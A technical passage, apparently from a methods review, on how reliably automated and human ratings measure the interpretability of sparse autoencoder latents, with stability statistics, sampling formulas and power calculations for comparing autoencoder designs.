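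The token limit on Claude's answers mattered even more. With a limit of 16 tokens, Claude scored 17%, slightly worse than guessing, on 20 latents that the researchers already knew responded to a single amino acid. With 512 tokens, it scored 97%. The shorter limit had cut off Claude's reasoning, and the program that read its answers could not process the truncated text. Without those 20 known latents, the team might have concluded that the whole dictionary was uninterpretable. Any study that scores latents automatically should include some that are known to be easy to interpret.

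### Scoring the same latents again

So far, the arithmetic has assumed that each latent has a fixed score. Van der Ben and colleagues (July 2026) tested this by scoring the same latents repeatedly while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They used dictionaries for Apertus-8B and for the much smaller Pythia-160M, and made four kinds of change:

- **Corpus:** the passages came from the Pile (the dictionaries' training data), C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia or computer code.
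- **Draw:** five times over, they picked ten passages at random from a latent's 100 strongest.
- **Explainer:** either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini wrote the description.
- **Paraphrase:** Gemini Flash reworded the description in three ways without changing its meaning.

Gemini Flash did all the scoring, using simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. For purity, the scorer marks which passages express the described concept, and the score is high if those passages activate the latent most strongly.

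The table gives the intraclass correlation (ICC) for each change, with Pythia first and Apertus second. The ICC would be near 1 if latents kept their scores.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
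| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Changing the passages made a far larger difference than rewording a description, which had little effect except on fuzzing. Some of the corpus effect is legitimate, because a latent for comments in assembly code has little to activate on in Wikipedia. But van der Ben and colleagues report poor agreement even between the Pile and C4, which are both general text. Specialised latents also can't explain the low figures for the draws, which all came from one corpus.

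In all five draws, Gemini described one Pythia latent in nearly the same words, as algebraic equations and variable assignments. The latent's detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Because the description had hardly changed, the researchers attributed the variation in simulation scores to the passages used for testing. Checking whether two runs give similar descriptions therefore won't show whether the scores are stable.

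The highest-scoring latents varied widely between draws, which is a concern for anyone who wants to pick out the best ones. The researchers compared the top ten latents from different draws. With simulation, the overlap was 0.82 times what random selection would give for Pythia and 0.97 times for Apertus, so two lists of ten typically shared one latent or none. Fuzzing did best on Pythia, at about six times chance, but that is still only two or three latents out of ten. Detection did poorly partly because of ties. Each latent had about 20 test passages, so its score could change only in steps of 0.05, which was roughly the standard deviation across latents. Many latents must therefore have had identical scores, which makes any top ten somewhat arbitrary.

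### Why the draws differed so much

The researchers describe average scores as stable across most conditions, which is true for detection but not for simulation or purity. The Pythia average for detection stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 in all five draws.

| Draw | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Purity, Pythia | Purity, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
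| 3 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 5 | −0.12 | −0.13 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

These swings are too large to be chance. If each latent's passages were chosen independently, the average simulation score over 239 Pythia latents should vary by only about 0.02 from draw to draw. The two models also have almost the same pattern, although their dictionaries have nothing in common. A likely cause is that each draw used the same random seed for every latent, so all latents got, say, their 3rd, 17th and 60th strongest passages, in the same order. Some selections would then be harder to predict for every latent at once.

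The ICC for draws counts a shift that affects all latents as disagreement, so it slightly understates how consistent the rankings were. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations suggests that removing the shifts would raise the ICC for simulation from −0.02 to about 0.12 for Pythia, and from −0.05 to about 0.04 for Apertus. Both values would still be very poor, and the top-ten comparison, which the shifts don't affect, also shows poor consistency.

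Simulation may also have been unusually noisy in this study. The paper defines it over tokens, as OpenAI did, but the printed prompt calls for one number per passage. If a test has ten passages, the correlation for a useless description would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.33. A correlation over every token should vary less.

Van der Ben and colleagues' conclusion that fuzzing is unreliable under every change needs similar caution. Their average fuzzing scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, only just above chance and far below Paulo and colleagues' median of about 0.75, so fuzzing seems to have barely worked in this setup. With so little difference between latents, the ICC would be low regardless of the method's merits.

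### Pipeline and architecture

Van der Ben and colleagues also compared three autoencoder designs (standard, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) and estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the design and how much from the four pipeline choices. For Pythia, design accounted for at most 2%, and the pipeline choices for the rest. For Apertus, design accounted for at most 3% on three of the scores and 15% on detection, although the main text gives 11% for detection.

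These percentages exclude differences between latents and add up to 100, so they show only how large the five sources are relative to each other. They are a strong reason not to compare scores from papers that used different text or different explainers. The simulation averages above differ by 0.65 between two draws from a single dictionary, far more than any published difference between designs is likely to be.

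They are a weaker reason to distrust a comparison within one paper. If a team scores two dictionaries with the same corpus, explainer and seeds, a shift that affects both will largely cancel out. Random errors on individual latents also affect the average less as the sample grows, so a dictionary's average score can be precise even when the individual scores are too noisy to identify its best latents.

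The study doesn't show that the designs are equally interpretable either. The researchers call all the Apertus differences small, but the average detection scores were 0.70 for BatchTopK and 0.62 for Matryoshka. Based on the published standard deviations and assuming equal sample sizes, that gap is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is closer to large than to small by the paper's own guide. Which design came out ahead also depended on the choice of score, since Matryoshka led on simulation, 0.68 to 0.51. For Pythia, both results were reversed.

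The study has considerable limits. It used one scorer and one layer of each model, with 100 to 267 latents per condition, and the researchers don't claim that the results hold for other scorers, layers or designs. The same model reworded and scored the descriptions, which could make scores look more robust to wording than they are, although the simulation and detection results held up when GPT-4o mini reworded the descriptions for Pythia. Human scores might be steadier, but no one has repeated the experiment with human raters.

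### A stability check and a checklist

The researchers propose that anyone who reports such scores should repeat the scoring several times, changing only the draw of passages. Across repeats, the ICC should be at least 0.5, and the top-ranked latents should overlap at least twice as much as chance predicts. Meeting both thresholds is a minimum requirement and does not make the score valid.

Both figures describe individual latents. Reporting the average from each draw is more useful for a claim about a whole dictionary. Averages of 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 would have immediately alerted a reader to how much the draws differ.

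Their reporting checklist covers the corpus, the number of activating examples and how the researchers selected them, the number of draws, the explainer's name and version, and at least one measure of stability. It leaves out three things readers also need to know: which model did the scoring, how many latents were in the sample, and which latents the researchers excluded before drawing it.

### A stratified sample

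A stratified sample can provide both the per-latent and the per-firing score from one set of ratings. The researchers divide the dictionary into groups by activation frequency, rate a fixed number of latents from each group, and then weight the results. Oikarinen and colleagues used the same principle when they favoured informative images and corrected for it afterwards. The estimate and its standard error are:

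$$\hat{S} = \sum_h W_h\,p_h \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}}$$

Here $p_h$ is the share of interpretable latents among the $n_h$ rated in group *h*. The weight $W_h$ is the group's share of all latents for the per-latent score, or its share of all firings for the per-firing score.

The table gives an invented example, a dictionary of 10,000 latents from which raters judge 300.

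| Group | Latents | Average activation frequency | Rated | Interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too rare to rate | 1,000 | Under 0.0001% | 0 | Unknown |
| Rare | 5,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 60 |
| Medium | 3,500 | 0.1% | 100 | 80 |
| Frequent | 500 | 2% | 100 | 30 |

An estimated 66% of the 9,000 latents that raters could judge are interpretable (3,000 + 2,800 + 150 = 5,950), with a 95% interval of about 6 percentage points either side. For the whole dictionary, the estimate is 59.5% if none of the unrated latents are interpretable and 69.5% if all of them are. Reporting both figures is more honest than leaving out the unrated latents without comment.

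The per-firing score weights the three rated groups by their average number of active latents per token, which is 0.5, 3.5 and 10. The weights are therefore 4%, 25% and 71%, and the estimate is 44%, with an interval of about 7 points either side. The unrated latents fire too rarely to affect the estimate. A simple random sample of 300 would have included only about 17 frequent latents, and the interval would have been about 16 points either side.

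The calculation treats all latents in a group as firing equally often, so the groups should be narrow. This matters most at the frequent end, where a handful of latents may account for much of the activity. Researchers should set the group boundaries and the pass mark before anyone sees a rating. If they publish the results for each group, readers can apply whichever weights suit their purpose.

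## Can human ratings tell one autoencoder design from another?

Researchers who propose a new autoencoder design usually show that it reconstructs activations more accurately than earlier designs at the same sparsity. They also need to show that people can understand its latents as well as those of earlier designs. Three papers in 2024 tested this with blind human ratings, and all three found similar ratings across designs. But raters judged only 50 to 171 latents per design, so the designs could still differ by enough to matter.

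### How the designs differ

An encoder gives every latent a score on each token. Most of the designs below differ in how they turn these scores into activations.

| Design | What it does |
|---|---|
| Standard ReLU | Sets negative scores to zero and relies on a sparsity penalty to keep most latents off |
| Gated | Decides separately whether a latent is on and how strongly, and penalises only the on-or-off decision |
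| TopK | Keeps the *K* highest scores on each token and sets the rest to zero |
| JumpReLU | Sets a score to zero unless it exceeds a threshold that training learns for each latent |
| Matryoshka | Trains nested dictionaries of several sizes together, so that the smallest has to reconstruct the activations without the others |
| Transcoder | Reads the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, where an autoencoder rebuilds its own input |

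Suppose three latents score 3.0, 1.2 and 0.4 on a token, and the 0.4 is only interference from other concepts. A standard autoencoder keeps all three unless it lowers every score. Lowering them by 0.5 removes the 0.4 but also shrinks the other two to 2.5 and 0.7. A JumpReLU autoencoder with a threshold of 0.5 removes the 0.4 and leaves the other two unchanged.

In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced the JumpReLU design for language models and trained it to reduce L0 directly. This is possible because the average number of active latents over many tokens changes smoothly as a threshold moves, even though the count on a single token does not. They estimated the rate of this change from the scores close to the threshold.

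A gated encoder whose two parts share their weights computes the same function as a JumpReLU encoder, so these two designs differ only in training. All the thresholding designs differ from the standard one mainly in how they treat weak activations, which raters see less often than strong ones. Large differences in ratings between these designs would therefore be surprising, and a useful study must be able to detect small ones.

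### The gated study

To compare gated and standard autoencoders, Rajamanoharan and colleagues asked experts to rate latents from two language models. Five experts rated 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B, and seven rated 192 from Gemma-7B. The latents came from several layers and from three sites within each layer: the MLP output, the residual stream and the output of attention, which moves information between tokens.

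The team paired each gated latent with a standard latent that the same person had rated, from the same model, layer and site. This gave 171 pairs. With "no" scored as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2, the difference within a pair ranges from −2 to 2. A strict rater gives lower ratings to both latents in a pair, so pairing largely cancels out differences in strictness. It also largely cancels out differences in how hard the layers are to interpret. Pairing can't remove the variation between individual latents, because the two latents in a pair are otherwise unrelated.

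To test whether gated latents got higher ratings, the team used the Wilcoxon-Pratt signed-rank test, which ranks the pairs by the size of their difference and compares the ranks of the pairs that favour each design. Many pairs are ties, and Pratt's version gives these the lowest ranks before setting them aside. In an invented set of ten pairs with five ties, three one-step differences and two two-step differences, each two-step difference gets a rank of 9.5 and each one-step difference a rank of 7, so a two-step difference counts only about 1.4 times as much. If the ties were dropped before ranking, the ranks would be 4.5 and 2, and a two-step difference would count 2.25 times as much.

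| Latents compared | Pairs | Mean difference (gated minus standard) | 90% interval | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 171 | 0.13 | 0 to 0.26 | 0.060 |
| MLP outputs | 57 | 0.40 | 0.18 to 0.63 | 0.003 |
| Attention outputs | 57 | 0.05 | −0.16 to 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Residual stream | 57 | −0.07 | −0.28 to 0.12 | 0.59 |

The overall result just missed the usual 5% significance threshold. Results were similar for the two language models, with intervals of −0.07 to 0.33 for Pythia and −0.04 to 0.29 for Gemma.

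The result for MLP outputs is much stronger. The difference of 0.40 is equivalent to one latent in five going from "no" to "yes". The team looked at three sites, which makes a chance finding more likely, but the p-value of 0.003 is still below 0.01 after multiplying by three. They also looked for differences between layers and between raters, so the result still needs to be confirmed on a new sample. The later JumpReLU study could not confirm it because it left out standard autoencoders.

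A debugging problem partly broke the blinding, because people rated the Gemma attention latents separately and so knew which site those latents came from. They still did not know which latents came from gated autoencoders, and the attention latents showed almost no difference between designs, so the lapse probably did little harm.

A greater limitation is that each latent had only one rater, so the team could not calculate a kappa or an intraclass correlation. It did find signs that raters differed in their judgments (p = 0.03 for Gemma). Getting a second rating for 50 of the latents would have taken two or three more hours and allowed the team to roughly estimate how well raters agreed.

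### What the gated study could have detected

The published interval is enough to work out how sensitive the study was. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the estimate, so the standard error is:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{0.26 - 0}{2 \times 1.645} \approx 0.079$$

For an 80% chance of a significant result in a one-sided test at the 5% level, the true difference has to be about 1.645 + 0.84 standard errors:

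$$\delta_{\min} \approx (1.645 + 0.84) \times 0.079 \approx 0.20$$

The study could therefore reliably detect only differences of about 0.2 or more, equivalent to one latent in ten going from "no" to "yes" or one in five moving up a single step. If the true difference were 0.13, the value the team measured, a study of this size would detect it only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 390 pairs.

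### "No difference found" and "no difference"

A non-significant result can mean that two designs are equally interpretable or that the study was too small to separate them. The interval helps distinguish these cases because it shows which differences the data rule out. Here it supports different answers to three questions about gated autoencoders.

| Question | Requirement for the 90% interval | Answer from 0 to 0.26 |
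|---|---|---|
| Are gated latents more interpretable? | All of it above 0 | Not established |
| Are they at most 0.1 worse? | All of it above −0.1 | Yes |
| Are the designs within 0.2 of each other? | All of it between −0.2 and 0.2 | Not established |

The abstract of the gated paper calls the two designs "similarly interpretable", which goes a little further than the data. The team concluded from the ratings that gated latents are "at least comparable", and the interval supports this well. This conclusion is also more useful to someone who wants better reconstruction and only needs to know that interpretability hasn't suffered. It holds for the average over all sites, but for the residual stream alone, the interval extends to gated latents being as much as 0.28 worse.

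To show that two designs are equivalent, researchers have to choose a margin before they collect any ratings, which is the largest difference they would be willing to ignore. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the new design is worse by more than the margin, and the other to rule out that it is better by more than the margin. Both tests succeed at the 5% level when the whole 90% interval lies inside the margin. If the designs are truly equal, the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of success is roughly:

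$$n \approx \frac{(1.645 + 1.28)^2\,s^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here *δ* is the margin and *s* is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. In the gated study, *s* was about 0.079 × √171, or 1.03. The table assumes this value of *s* and three minutes per latent.

| Margin | Equivalent share of latents going from "no" to "yes" | Pairs needed | Rating time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15% | 100 | 10 hours |
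| 0.2 | 10% | 230 | 23 hours |
| 0.1 | 5% | 910 | 91 hours |
| 0.05 | 2.5% | 3,600 | 360 hours |

These figures are the best case. If one design is really 0.05 better, it takes about 2,600 pairs to show that the difference is below 0.1. By comparison, the human check of *C²R* covered 30 latents.

A margin of 0.1 seems reasonable for most purposes, and 91 hours of rating is manageable for a group that trains hundreds of autoencoders. Those hours should go into rating new latents, because a second rating of the same latent reduces only rater error, while rating a new one also reduces sampling error.

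### JumpReLU, TopK and gated autoencoders

The JumpReLU study was more balanced. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained autoencoders of all three types on Gemma 2 9B, each with about 131,000 latents. They trained each type on layers 9, 20 and 31, at the same three sites in each layer as before, and at three levels of sparsity, with an average of about 20, 75 or 150 active latents. This gave 81 autoencoders. Five people each rated one latent from every autoencoder, in random order, giving 405 ratings, or 135 per type.

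Raters saw examples from the whole range of activation and judged whether the latent was mostly monosemantic. Because a threshold changes the weak activations, this question is better for comparing these designs than the one in the gated study, which emphasised the strongest examples.

The three designs had similar shares of "yes", "maybe" and "no", which the paper shows in a chart without percentages. If 70% of a design's latents got a "yes", the 95% interval would run from about 62% to 78%. Every rater judged every autoencoder, so a paired analysis could have been more precise than the chart's separate intervals for each design. But with the same spread as in the gated study, the paired 90% interval would extend about 0.15 either side of the measured difference, so even a measured difference of zero would not have established equivalence within 0.1.

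*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which accompanied the public release of more than 400 JumpReLU autoencoders, reprinted the results. It reported "little discernible difference" between the designs on both human ratings and automated scores. This wording is accurate because it describes what the raters could discern.

The automated scores in the JumpReLU study came from a far larger sample of 1,000 latents from each of 154 autoencoders. Gemini Flash scored the latents by simulation, on the same passages it had used to write the explanations. JumpReLU latents scored slightly higher on average than gated ones, a "small but notable" improvement according to the paper. With roughly 50,000 latents per design, even a trivial difference can be statistically clear, which is the opposite of the problem with a small human study, so researchers need to choose a margin here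 too.

The automated comparison also included a JumpReLU autoencoder with random weights, which scored markedly worse, so the score can be used to detect a bad dictionary. The human study had no such control, so we don't know how large a difference its raters would have noticed.

Random samples also usually miss the clearest known difference between these designs. JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries contain more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than gated dictionaries do, and these latents tend to be harder to interpret. They make up less than 0.06% of a dictionary, or fewer than 79 of 131,000 latents, so a sample of 135 has less than a one in ten chance of including any. But in a dictionary with 75 latents active at a time, 79 such latents would account for at least 8 of those active on an average token, or more than a tenth. Two designs can therefore have equal per-latent scores but different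 per-firing scores, and human ratings have been used only for the per-latent comparison.

### Transcoders

Researchers use transcoders to trace how the latents in one layer affect those in another, which is difficult with autoencoders because an MLP lies between the two sets of latents. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) compared 50 random latents from a transcoder with 50 from a sparse autoencoder, both from layer 15 of Pythia-410M. They shuffled the latents, judged each one from the examples that activated it most strongly, and learned which latents were the transcoder's only after judging all 100.

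| Judgment | Transcoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Maybe | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |
| Interpretable, but fires on a single token regardless of context | 6 | 16 |

The last row is part of the first. On the 0–2 scale, the transcoder averaged 1.80 and the autoencoder 1.68. The difference of 0.12 is almost the same as in the gated study, and its 90% interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.30. Dunefsky and colleagues concluded that the two are about equally interpretable and that transcoders "incur no penalties". The data support the claim that transcoder latents are not much worse, but the latents could also be considerably better.

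*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) later used automated scores on several models and reported that transcoders are significantly more interpretable. The human result doesn't contradict this. If the true shares of interpretable latents were 82% and 76%, as in the human-rated sample, a study would need about 720 latents from each dictionary to detect the difference reliably.

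The two designs differed more strikingly in the kind of pattern people found. Of the interpretable latents, 42% in the autoencoder fired on a single token regardless of context, compared with 15% in the transcoder. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time, assuming the researchers classified these latents while still blind to the design. Like the single-token latents from random language models, these are easy to understand but reveal little about what a model has learned. A yes-or-no rating counts them the same as latents that respond to an idea in context. Recording the type of pattern takes a rater a few more seconds and may separate designs better than the rating does.

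### What the comparisons held constant

Sparsity, width and layer can all affect how interpretable a latent looks, so a comparison of autoencoder designs has to match them. Otherwise, a difference in ratings may come from one of them rather than from the design. The three human studies matched them to different degrees.

All three studies matched latents by layer across designs. In the gated study, ratings of Gemma latents differed between layers (p = 0.003), but the overall difference between designs was not significant. If the team had drawn gated latents from one layer and standard latents from another, the layer could easily have created or hidden a difference between designs. Dunefsky and colleagues also trained their autoencoder on the MLP's input, the same input a transcoder takes. The examples a rater sees depend on when a latent fires, so it made sense for both kinds of latent to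 respond to the same activations.

The standard and gated autoencoders in the gated study differed in width. A gated autoencoder takes up to 50% more computation to train, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the standard ones 50% more latents. The paper's results tables list most of the standard dictionaries with 196,608 latents and most of the gated ones with 131,072, although an appendix gives the widths the other way round. The difference in width could have affected the ratings in either direction, because wider dictionaries tend to have narrower latents.

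Autoencoders of equal width can differ greatly in how many latents ever fire. Two of the standard autoencoders for the residual stream in layer 20 of Gemma-7B had the same width and similar sparsity, with 25 and 28 latents active on average, but about 6,100 latents (3%) were alive in one and about 174,000 (88%) in the other. Researchers should therefore match the number of live latents as well as the width.

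Sparsity is the hardest to match because there are two sensible ways to do it. The next table shows three autoencoders from the same layer. Loss recovered measures how well the language model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its real activations. At 100%, it predicts as well as with the real activations, and at 0%, it does as badly as with the activations set to zero.

| Autoencoder | Average active latents | Loss recovered |
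|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.8 | 97.15% |
| Gated, same sparsity | 28.0 | 98.53% |
| Gated, same reconstruction | 12.3 | 97.14% |

Comparing the standard autoencoder with the gated one in the second row tests whether better reconstruction makes latents less interpretable. Comparing it with the one in the third row tests whether switching to the gated design makes latents clearer at the same quality of reconstruction. Gated latents could get equal ratings in one comparison and higher ratings in the other. The paper's account of the ratings doesn't include how sparse the rated dictionaries were, so it is unclear which comparison the difference of 0.13 reflects.

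The JumpReLU study matched sparsity at three levels, but this left only 45 latents per design at each level, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 27 percentage points or more. If TopK latents were clearer than JumpReLU latents at 20 active latents and less clear at 150, ratings pooled across levels could look identical for the two designs.

Researchers already compare reconstruction by training each design at several sparsity levels and plotting a curve. They could also plot the share of latents that people rate as interpretable against the loss recovered. Readers could then compare the designs at whatever quality of reconstruction they need. Rating 230 pairs at each of five sparsity levels would be enough for a margin of 0.2 at every point and would take about 115 hours.
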